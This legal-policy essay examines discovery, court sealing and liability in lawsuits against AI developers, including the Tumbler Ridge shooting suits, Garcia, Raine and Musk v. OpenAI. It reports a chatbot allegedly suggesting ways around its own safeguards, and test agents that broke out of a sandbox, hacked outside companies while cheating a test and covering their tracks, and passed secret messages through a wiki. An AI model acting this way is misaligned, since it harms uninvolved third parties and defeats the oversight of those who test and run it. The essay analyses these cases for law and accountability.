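Discovery lets one party demand papers it could not demand outside court, and it reaches a great deal of irrelevant material. Some of those papers belong to the plaintiff. Grossman gives the example of a woman who says a contraceptive device made her infertile and may have to disclose her sexual history. If she expects it to become public, she may decide not to sue. In a suit against an AI developer, the files handed over might also contain the conversations of thousands of users who have nothing to do with the case.

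Companies have a similar interest in their trade secrets. A competitor might read the records of a lawsuit against a developer and learn how the developer trains its models. The secret could then lose its value even if the developer won the case.

Confidentiality can also make discovery cheaper and faster. Suppose Calder asks for 100,000 documents. If the developer trusts a protective order, it can check them quickly. If they might end up in a newspaper, its lawyers will read each one more carefully. At an extra $5 per document, that would add $500,000, which could make the request disproportionate to her claim. The legal scholar Arthur Miller warned that judges who could not easily restrict publication might restrict discovery itself. Engstrom and colleagues reply that any privacy concern serious enough to justify refusing the documents would also be good cause for a protective order, but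 this does not address the cost of review.

Grossman also notes that a plaintiff can accept money for her silence. If the law forbade confidential settlements, Calder would lose the extra $200,000, and the developer might be less willing to settle at all. That would hurt injured people, many of whom need the money soon. But the developer is paying partly to keep other victims uninformed, and neither Calder nor the developer has any reason to consider those victims' losses.

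Grossman was arguing against the Sunshine in Litigation Act, a bill that would have required judges to consider public health and safety before approving secrecy. Mark Kravitz, a federal judge who then chaired the committee on civil rules, objected that judges would have to search "truckloads of documents" for dangers before they understood the case. Few judges could recognize the one important memo among a million pages at that stage.

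This is a good argument for letting parties exchange documents under a protective order, but a much weaker one for sealing court filings. By summary judgment, the lawyers have picked out the documents that matter, so a judge who could not review all 50,000 of Calder's pages could still review the 300 attached to her brief. Reformers generally accept that trade secrets and personal privacy deserve protection, so the two sides disagree mainly about how closely judges should check, and when.

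Texas and Florida have limited secrecy about public dangers since 1990, so they are the obvious places to look for the delays Grossman predicts, but he cites none from either state.

### Proposed reforms

Members of Congress introduced versions of the Sunshine in Litigation Act every few years from around 1990 to the late 2010s, but none became law. Most state bills failed too. Florida's law forbids court orders that conceal a "public hazard". Virginia has a narrower law for injury and death cases. It lets lawyers share material covered by a protective order with lawyers in similar cases, subject to some restrictions, so that later plaintiffs can build on earlier discovery.

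In 2020 the law professor Eugene Volokh and two advocacy groups proposed a national rule on sealing. A judge could not rule on a sealing request until at least seven days after the court posted it online, which would give outsiders time to object. Sealed documents would become public 60 days after the case ended unless someone renewed the seal. The federal rules committee has so far seemed inclined to leave things as they are, partly because it doubts that improper sealing is widespread, though the 2026 study gives it much less reason to doubt this.

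Engstrom and colleagues also want a national rule with a strict standard that would override the faulty local ones. They admit this may not be enough, since judges already ignore the clear wording of Rule 26(c). Their more promising idea is to pay the legal fees of outsiders who get records unsealed, as courts often do for people who improve a class-action settlement by objecting to it. A newspaper or safety group would then have a financial reason to seek unsealing when Calder's lawyer will not. The fees would have to depend on the value of what became public, because otherwise some lawyers would make a business of unsealing trivial records.

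### Files on AI safety tests

Some of an AI developer's records should not be published in full. Suppose Calder obtains a report on the agent's pre-release tests. It shows that the agent broke into an outside network in three of 1,000 trials and that the head of safety read this result a month before the launch. It also includes the exact instructions that got the agent past its safeguards. Other victims and voters have good reason to want the test results and to know when the head of safety read them. The instructions would mostly help criminals, and might stay dangerous for as long as people used the model. A report on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would raise the same problem with higher stakes.

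Existing sealing law can deal with this if judges apply it by blacking out the instructions and leaving the rest public. A developer would be tempted to call every embarrassing passage dangerous, and few judges could tell on their own which passages are, so they might need to appoint an independent expert. But better sealing decisions would help only with documents that someone has filed with the court.

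The most useful reform for safety tests is probably a less noticed part of the failed federal bill, which would have stopped courts from enforcing orders that prevent a party from giving information to a federal or state agency. Officials could then read the dangerous instructions without publishing them, and no judge would have to search the files in advance. Robert Bilott was able to send DuPont's records on PFOA to the EPA only because a judge refused DuPont's request to stop him. Under such a law, the Meltons could have taken their evidence to the car-safety agency. The law should also cover settlements, because otherwise a developer could pay the plaintiff to stay silent at the end of the case.

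Such a rule might make companies somewhat more reluctant to hand over documents, and some plaintiffs would use the threat of a report to demand more money. A larger weakness is that the agency might do nothing, as the DEA did for years with its data on opioid shipments. The public would need to see at least the redacted test results to know that the agency had something to act on.

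## What lawsuits have revealed about AI developers so far

In December 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco released most of a mass shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which victims of the shooting had quoted in lawsuits against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot. OpenAI wanted to keep the conversations secret, and the judge had to separate dangerous instructions from evidence that the public had a right to see.

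Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted more than 30 lawsuits over chatbots, mostly about ChatGPT, before another 30 were filed on a single day in September. They concern suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. The suits have revealed a great deal about what people and chatbots wrote to each other, but the public has learned about developers' internal safety decisions mainly from employees, journalists and the companies themselves.

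### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an education assistant and injured about two dozen other people before killing herself.

Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account over scenarios of gun violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. She opened a second account and kept using the chatbot. The company says it learned of the second account only after the shooting.

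None of this came from a lawsuit. The Wall Street Journal reported the flagging, and The Canadian Press (2026) repeated its account on February 21, more than two weeks before anyone sued. OpenAI had already contacted the police about the shooter. The company acknowledged that it had considered alerting them in 2025 and decided against it, according to Fortune (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town in April he was "deeply sorry" about that decision.

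The parents of a critically wounded girl were the first to sue, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia on March 9. Their lawyers said they wanted "to learn the whole truth" about the shooting, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). On April 29, seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that the company was negligent, supplied a defective product and aided and abetted the shooter. American discovery rules may help them, since Canadian courts normally let a plaintiff question only one company representative under oath.

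Unlike most plaintiffs, these families could describe OpenAI's alleged carelessness in detail before seeing any of its files, because they already knew that the company had flagged the account and kept quiet. In one complaint, lawyers for Maya Gebala, a gravely injured 12-year-old, also allege that a safety team reviewed the chats and urged managers to notify the authorities, but that the managers only closed the account.

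Thirty people who had been at the school filed their own complaints on September 2 and added the allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team had overruled the safety team. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, runs the global affairs team, which handles public relations. In one complaint, a teacher makes this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they suspect but cannot yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said the investigators reported to him and that public relations played no part.

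Internal messages or sworn testimony could show who is right, but neither had become public by early December. In *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Brumfiel, 2026), Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, said the company's silence did not surprise him and blamed "incompetence and greed". But he worked there in 2024, so he is better placed to describe the team's culture than a decision made in June 2025.

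The two sides also tried mediation, but it failed. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had walked away, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Eby was supporting the families and planning to sue, so his account is partisan.

The province filed its own suit in California on September 21. Its lawyers wrote that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). When the B.C. government (2026) hired California lawyers in July, it said it wanted support for rebuilding the community, including a new school. It also wanted information. Attorney General Niki Sharma said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).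 As a plaintiff, the province can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over that history.

### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn the police

*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' suits. One of its main arguments concerns duty, an element of negligence that is easy to establish in most injury cases. The general duty to avoid injuring others does not usually include protecting a stranger from someone else.

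The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff* (1976). A patient told his therapist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman. Nobody warned her, and he later killed her. California's highest court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. A state statute now limits the therapist's liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

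Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". A therapist has training and knows the patient, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. The requirement of an identifiable victim could also hurt the plaintiffs, because the targets reported from the shooter's chats include a shopping mall in Edmonton and a high-rise in Calgary, both hundreds of miles from the school.

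The plaintiffs have two good replies. First, courts also recognize a duty when the defendant's own conduct made the danger worse. Gebala's lawyers say that GPT-4o, the model the shooter used, "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". If they can prove this, OpenAI did more than fail to call the police. Second, their claim that the model was defective doesn't depend on a duty to call the police.

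They can also argue that a special relationship need not resemble the one between a therapist and a patient. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. OpenAI had singled out this user, reviewed her conversations and decided what to do about her, so it knew much more than Ball's phone company would know about a caller. Its policy is also to notify the police when chats show an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That policy does not create a legal duty by itself, but it makes it harder to argue that reporting is impractical.

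The number of harmless people reported to the police depends on which accounts a court requires the company to report. Suppose the software flags 50,000 accounts a year for violence, reviewers judge 1,000 of them credible threats, and one of those 1,000 users goes on to attack someone. If the company had to report every flagged account, it would report 49,999 people who attacked nobody, many of them perhaps ill or writing fiction. That number would fall to 999 if it had to report only the threats that reviewers found credible. This seems much more reasonable, but it would give the company a reason to hire fewer reviewers, because it would have to report only what they found. Ramakrishnan identified the same problem with safety tests. A court could reduce it by also treating inadequate review as careless.

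Even if the judge recognizes a duty, the plaintiffs must prove causation. They would have to show that the police would have acted on a report in June 2025, and that this would probably have prevented a shooting eight months later.

OpenAI has made a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman widowed in the attack says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a stronger argument about what OpenAI knew, because the company had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account.

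### Judge Corley's order on the chat logs

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs quoted the shooter's chats in their complaints, but those passages were redacted in the public versions. Some of the conversations leaked anyway. The magazine Mother Jones published two articles in the fall, the second of which quoted several unnamed sources. It reported that ChatGPT had suggested ways around its own safeguards and had advised the shooter on an ammunition device she had 3D-printed.

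On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the conversations secret. OpenAI and Altman had not "met their burden" of giving specific, compelling reasons for sealing that outweighed the public's usual right of access, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). They had offered three reasons, and she accepted none of them:

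- **The police investigation.** Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it.
- **Privacy.** OpenAI referred only vaguely to British Columbia's privacy law. The sealing motions had been pending for more than a month, and nobody in the province had come forward to claim a privacy interest.
- **The Stored Communications Act.** This American law restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but OpenAI had not shown that it applies to ChatGPT.

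Corley called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already published many of the conversations. The leak therefore informed the public and also helped the plaintiffs in court.

Corley did allow some redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested. The main ones cover "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. The two sides have 14 days to propose a narrow way of filing those passages under seal. But she refused the plaintiffs' request to hide possible sexual content involving a minor because, she reasoned, a central issue in the case is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

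Her order is close to what the law on sealing requires. Most judges do not meet those requirements, according to Engstrom and colleagues. She had more help than most judges because the plaintiffs and a government both argued against broad secrecy, whereas most sealing requests are unopposed.

The release took place on December 8, as she had ordered. *'Barbie with a body count'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the newly readable complaints describe conversations from the spring of 2025 in which Van Rootselaar said she thought about carrying out "a mass casualty attack". ChatGPT first responded that dark thoughts without any intention to act were more common than people realize. When she later wrote about attacking the Edmonton mall and asked what would stop her, its reply included "I'm not calling the cops. I'm not turning you in." About six months before the shooting, and therefore after OpenAI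 had banned her first account, she was asking how people online would remember her.

In a motion to dismiss, published the day before with fewer redactions, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on the motion, adds that she complained about the newer version of ChatGPT after a series of cautious replies. OpenAI says her use then fell by more than 90%. The plaintiffs had claimed that updates in fall 2025 made violent material easier for her to get.

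Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can refuse hundreds of requests and still encourage someone in other conversations. OpenAI's figures may even help the plaintiffs, because 1,800 refusals to one user left a long record of warning signs. Some of those refusals, though, may have had nothing to do with violence.

It is unclear from public reports whether the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the logs through discovery or some other way. The logs are therefore best treated as quotations in a complaint, and OpenAI disputes the selection.

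### *Garcia* and the free speech defense

In October 2024, Megan Garcia brought the first prominent lawsuit over a chatbot's alleged role in a suicide. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died that February after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented personalities. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had close business ties to the company. Her complaint quoted the chats at length.

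The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech. In her view, the defendants had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

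The judge also treated the app as a product where Garcia's complaint was about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, and not about the ideas in the conversations. This was an important step for plaintiffs because, when van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024, courts most often said that software was not a product. But the ruling came from one trial judge at an early stage of the case, and no other court has to follow it.

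No appeals court will review it in this case either. In January 2026, before any jury had heard the case, the defendants agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not publish the terms, and in April Brumfiel still described the case as in settlement talks. Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators were also pressing the company by then, so Garcia's suit was probably only part of the reason.

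Developers continue to raise free speech as a defense. In the Florida State University case, the widow has argued that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Brumfiel that chatbots should not count as defective products and questioned whether lawsuits are the right way to regulate speech. He also worries that strict rules would make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

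Goldman's concern is more persuasive for some claims than for others. A company that owed damages whenever a reader acted on a dark story might stop its model from writing dark stories at all. A rule requiring a company to check a user's age, or to act on its own reviewers' warnings, does much less to restrict what anyone may write.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, offers a different defense. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a person whom a Facebook user defames can usually sue the user but not Facebook. A chatbot's developer has more difficulty using this defense, because the developer's own model composes the reply. The defense is more plausible when a chatbot repeats a passage from somebody's website. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 oral argument that the law would not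 protect text an AI generates, but the Supreme Court has not decided how far the defense extends. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia's suit, but OpenAI has raised it in another suicide case.

### *Raine* and the coordinated California cases

OpenAI invoked Section 230 in its defense against a lawsuit by Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), which also represents the Tumbler Ridge families, describes the August 2025 suit as the first wrongful death case against OpenAI. The Raines allege that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

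Adam Raine's parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone, so they did not need discovery to learn what the chatbot had written. Their complaint says that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. Plaintiffs and OpenAI have made much the same arguments over Tumbler Ridge.

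The Washington Post reported in July 2024, from employees' accounts, that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o. The Raines later made the same claim in their lawsuit. Discovery could test it by making OpenAI produce the testing schedule and related messages. But discovery also lets the company question the family. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial, and for any photographs and eulogies. Hadfield and Ryan's idea that both sides must answer as equals looks less attractive when one side is a grieving family.

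OpenAI published an estimate the same month that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that is roughly 1.2 million people a week. The Raines' suit may have encouraged the company to publish this, but no court ordered it to.

California has grouped many similar cases before a single judge in San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431). This saves the parties from repeating discovery in every case. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the advocacy group Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's state courts before October 2026, and many of them had joined the proceeding. The group filed four more on October 14, the same day that eight state attorneys general sued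 OpenAI.

Tech Justice Law (2026) describes three of the new cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15 after three months of talking to ChatGPT. His family say the conversations began as philosophical discussions and convinced him that life was suffering. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of using the chatbot made them psychotic and that they are now recovering. They accuse OpenAI of exploiting vulnerable users to keep them talking.

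These are plaintiffs' accounts, and causation will be hard to prove because suicide and psychosis usually have several causes. A company could also point to the much larger number of users who talked to the same model about similar things without harm. The plaintiffs would reply that OpenAI owed a duty of care to the users it could see were in trouble.

Proceeding No. 5431 does not seem to have produced a trial, a settlement or a public collection of OpenAI's records so far. Tech Justice Law mentioned no damaging internal documents when it announced the October suits, though it would have had good reason to publicize any. Coordinating the suits could still matter a great deal, since a single set of discovery requests might obtain files on GPT-4o's design and release that no individual family could afford to search.

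### Sworn testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*

The most direct evidence about a safety decision inside OpenAI has come from Elon Musk's lawsuit, which did not involve an injury. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued the company in 2024, arguing that its leaders had betrayed its founding as a charity. He lost in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late, but by then his lawyers had questioned many of the people who ran the company.

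In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified about a 52-page memo he had sent to independent directors before they briefly removed Altman in 2023. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever acknowledged that much of his material had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, so some of the memo was secondhand.

OpenAI's deployment safety board reviews new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board, and that this was untrue. Altman defended his honesty on the stand. The Wall Street Journal had already published the outline of the story in March 2025, but Murati now had to tell it under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge her.

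Defenders of discovery hope for this kind of evidence, in which a senior executive describes how a company handled its own safety process. But Musk's role complicates the democratic argument, because he was one of the richest people in the world and ran a competing AI company. He could afford years of litigation, had a motive to embarrass OpenAI, and did not need to settle. A bereaved family has much less money and a stronger reason to accept a settlement offer.

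### A suit to stop five developers

In November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, seeking an injunction rather than damages. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which lists Irreplaceable Education Fund as the first plaintiff, they argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their most advanced systems, and that the companies "must be stopped".

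This suit relies on a California statute that forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so it is not strictly a tort suit. The plaintiffs do not have to prove an injury like Calder's, but they must show that they lost money or property, which is difficult for an advocacy group. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time or other resources to respond to the practice it is challenging.

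The opening pages cite news reports of AI agents that escaped or broke into other people's systems, and the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic wrote that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These admissions are important, but they were already public.

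The case could reveal much more if it reaches discovery. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can ask mainly about one user and the model she talked to. Public Citizen and its partners are challenging whether five companies can control their systems at all, so their lawyers could plausibly request test results and incident reports from all five. The companies will probably respond that a judge should leave such a broad question to the legislature. Shapiro's objection to lawsuits as democracy applies especially clearly here, since four private groups are asking one court to restrain an entire industry.

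### Evidence about safety practice

The table groups the main facts about safety practice by where the public first learned them. It leaves out the chats, which reached the public through families, leaks and complaints.

| Fact or allegation | First public source | What a lawsuit added |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter in 2025 without telling police | Press report, then the company | Alleged details, in complaints |
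| Global affairs staff overruled the safety team | Complaint; OpenAI denies it | No public proof yet |
| ChatGPT refused the shooter more than 1,800 times | The company, in a court filing | The reason for disclosing it |
| OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week | Employees, through the press | A claim that discovery could test |
| About 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning | The company | Perhaps some pressure to publish |
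| Altman wrongly said a model could skip a safety review | Press report | Testimony under oath |

Only the last of these facts is supported by public sworn evidence, which comes from Musk's case. The injury suits have so far mostly repeated what insiders had told reporters, or added unproven allegations. The four earlier sets of lawsuits were partly similar, since outsiders had often found the danger before the company's records became public.

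The chats provide some evidence about safety because they show what got past OpenAI's safeguards, at least for a few users. A company that promises "zero tolerance" for violent uses should have to explain replies like those in the Tumbler Ridge complaints. But plaintiffs' lawyers choose the worst conversations. If a model gives dangerous encouragement in 20 of 10,000 conversations about violence, someone reading a complaint that quotes all 20 cannot tell whether the failure rate is 0.2% or 20%, or whether the company knew the rate when it released the model.

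A larger supply of chats does not necessarily help either. In December 2025 a federal magistrate judge again refused to lift an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs to newspapers suing it for copyright infringement. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she relied partly on a protective order to safeguard users' privacy. A sample of that size could show how often a model behaves badly, but the newspapers wanted it for a different purpose, and the public cannot see it.

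It may be too early to expect more. The first Tumbler Ridge suit was nine months old when the chats came out, whereas 15 years passed between Rose Cipollone's suit and the opening of the tobacco archive. Discovery may have to wait for a ruling on OpenAI's motions to dismiss, and *Garcia*, which got past that stage, ended in a settlement. If Corley lets the negligence claims proceed, the plaintiffs could ask how many credible threats OpenAI's reviewers found in 2025, how many they wanted to report and who made the final decision, none of which can be learned from a chat log.

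## Whether strict liability opens the courts to third parties, and what it does to discovery

Most injury suits against AI developers so far concern people who talked to a chatbot or were attacked by someone who did. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a harm more like Ruth Calder's. Several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that no human had directly told them to do this.

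Strict liability would make it easier for injured third parties to sue, because they would not have to prove that the developer was careless. But a developer's internal safety files are relevant to a lawsuit because they help show whether it was careless. Strict liability could therefore let more third parties sue while leaving them and the public knowing less about what went wrong.

### Agents that broke into other organizations

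OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test with reduced safeguards. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) writes that the agents hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company while trying to cheat on the test and cover their tracks. Published counts of the agents range from 700, in the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, to about 1,200, in a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

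OpenAI has since admitted to more incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki to pass secret messages, exposed images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and got into a restricted portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems during tests, and Google has said that Gemini hacked three companies in May.

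Customers' agents can do similar things on a smaller scale. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else.

There are few precedents on who pays when an AI model goes rogue, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Hugging Face is a useful test case because it knows who hacked it and can afford lawyers.

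### What Hugging Face would have to prove

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it could establish a duty of care more easily than the Tumbler Ridge families can. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so Hugging Face would not have to argue that OpenAI should have protected it from someone else.

To prove breach, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI tested the agents carelessly, for example by relaxing their safeguards without containing them securely enough. OpenAI's published account probably gives Hugging Face enough to survive a motion to dismiss. OpenAI could answer that developers need to test models with reduced safeguards to learn what they can do, and that the industry has no settled standard for containing them. This defense should weaken with time. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that if such hacks become more frequent, victims will find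 it easier to argue that a developer should have foreseen them.

Hugging Face would also have to prove causation, though OpenAI has already admitted that its agents were responsible. Under negligence, Hugging Face would have to show in addition that better precautions would have stopped the agents. Under strict liability, it would only have to show that the agents caused its loss, so removing the breach requirement makes causation easier to prove too.

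Hugging Face's biggest problem may be that a hacked company's losses are typically mostly financial, and neither negligence nor strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities usually covers such losses. The company pays engineers and outside investigators, rebuilds its servers and perhaps loses customers. Hugging Face could argue that corrupted data is damaged property, but courts disagree about this. Calder is in a better position because her losses were physical.

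The federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, partly fills this gap. A victim can sue under it after losing at least $5,000, including the cost of investigating the break-in and restoring data. But the victim must prove that someone intended the unauthorized access. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, notes that a person who knowingly did what these agents do would be committing a crime, and that the question is harder when the actor is an AI agent. The act also rules out civil claims for negligently designed software. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Weil fears that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that the victim might have nobody to sue under existing law. He slightly overstates the problem, since Calder has a claim in negligence, but he may be nearly right about Hugging Face.

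| Barrier | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | Victim must prove it | Victim need not prove it |
| Expert witnesses | On the attack and on safety practice | Mostly on the attack |
| Causation | Carelessness caused the loss | The agent caused the loss |
| Purely financial loss | Usually no compensation | Usually none, unless a statute provides it |
| Small losses | Seldom worth a lawyer's time | Worth it more often |
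| Developer cannot pay | Victim goes unpaid | Victim goes unpaid |

### Which victims would gain

Strict liability would make the most difference to victims with moderate losses, because their lawyers would need to hire fewer experts. Suppose it costs $60,000 to trace an attack and another $240,000 to show that the developer's testing was careless. The lawyer takes a third of any award and recovers these costs only if the case succeeds. Under negligence, with a 50% chance of winning, the lawyer breaks even on a claim of $900,000. Under strict liability, the lawyer spends only the $60,000. If the chance of winning rises to 80%, the break-even claim falls to $45,000. Including the lawyer's time would raise both figures, but the gap would still be large.

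Calder could probably find a lawyer under either rule. A dentist who lost $100,000 when an agent wiped her appointment system might find one only under strict liability. The Australian who lost a place in a fitness class would not find a lawyer under either rule, unless the same agent had bumped thousands of people and a lawyer could combine their claims.

Courts could achieve part of this without abandoning negligence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would apply similar reasoning to AI models, though the plaintiff's lawyer would still have to prepare for evidence that the developer had been careful.

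Outsiders also have an advantage over many users under either rule, because they never signed an arbitration clause. This is less certain when the victim is also a customer, and Hugging Face's employees may well use ChatGPT. A widower sued Disney after his wife ate at a restaurant in a Disney shopping complex and died of an allergic reaction. In 2024 Disney tried to send the suit to arbitration because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. Disney gave up after a public outcry, so no court ruled on the argument, but a developer could try something similar.

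Victims who don't know what harmed them gain nothing from either rule. According to Kahn, Anthropic told the State Department about its agent's visa forms and the Philadelphia police about the agent's false murder tip only months afterwards, and seems to have found the incidents by going back through its own logs. Even a victim who can identify the agent may not know whom to sue. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open model hosted by a cloud company. Strict liability for developers would partly settle this by making the developer pay, but the victim would still have to show whose model the agent used.

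### Admitting liability to keep files closed

If strict liability applied to Calder's case, the developer could admit that its agent shut down her freezers and that it owes her whatever she lost, leaving only the amount in dispute. Its lawyers would then object that the head of safety's emails are not relevant to any claim or defense, and a judge might well agree under Rule 26(b)(1).

Trucking companies already use a similar tactic, admitting liability for a driver's negligence to block a second claim. An employer has to pay for an employee's careless driving even if the employer wasn't careless, but an injured person may also accuse it of hiring a driver it knew to be dangerous. In *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff cannot pursue this second claim once the employer has admitted liability for the driver's negligence. The jury had heard about the driver's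 earlier accidents, including one 16 days before the crash, and the court ordered a new trial. Other states are divided. Georgia's highest court abandoned the same rule in 2020 because a state statute requires juries to divide fault among everyone responsible.

*Diaz* concerned evidence at trial, not discovery, but a plaintiff who has no claim about how the company chose its drivers also has much less reason to see its personnel files. An AI developer's test results could become irrelevant in the same way.

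This matters little to Weil's theory, which depends on what developers expect to pay. It is a bigger problem for Lahav, who values what lawsuits reveal, and for Hadfield and Ryan, who want the powerful to have to answer. Calder would receive money but no explanation, like the September 11 families who accepted government compensation.

A developer might not want to admit liability often, though. An admission could attract other victims, and in a large case the developer might still want to contest the damages. Strict liability would also bring more suits. Suppose agents break into 100 businesses. Under negligence, ten sue and five get to see the developer's safety files. Under strict liability, 60 sue, and the developer admits liability in 54 of those cases. If the other six plaintiffs can find some reason to demand the files, six will see them, one more than under negligence. If the developer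 admits liability in 58 cases, only two will. Either way, the public can read 60 complaints instead of ten and learn more about how often agents cause harm, though not why.

### What would keep the files open

Punitive damages are the best-established reason to look at a company's files in a strict liability case. In *Beshada* (1982), New Jersey's highest court held that asbestos companies sued for failing to warn could not defend themselves by arguing that nobody had known of the danger. This removed a defense but also made the companies' actual knowledge less relevant. Four years later, in *Fischer*, the same court allowed punitive damages in a strict liability asbestos case, which made the company's knowledge relevant again. In 2017, a California appeals court similarly held that a trucking company's admission of liability does not bar a claim for punitive damages against it.

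But a plaintiff usually needs some sign of recklessness to make such a claim, and the best evidence of it is in the defendant's files. In Florida's state courts, a plaintiff cannot ask for punitive damages without first showing some evidence for them. Hugging Face could cite OpenAI's own account of the reduced safeguards, but Calder might have only the break-in as evidence.

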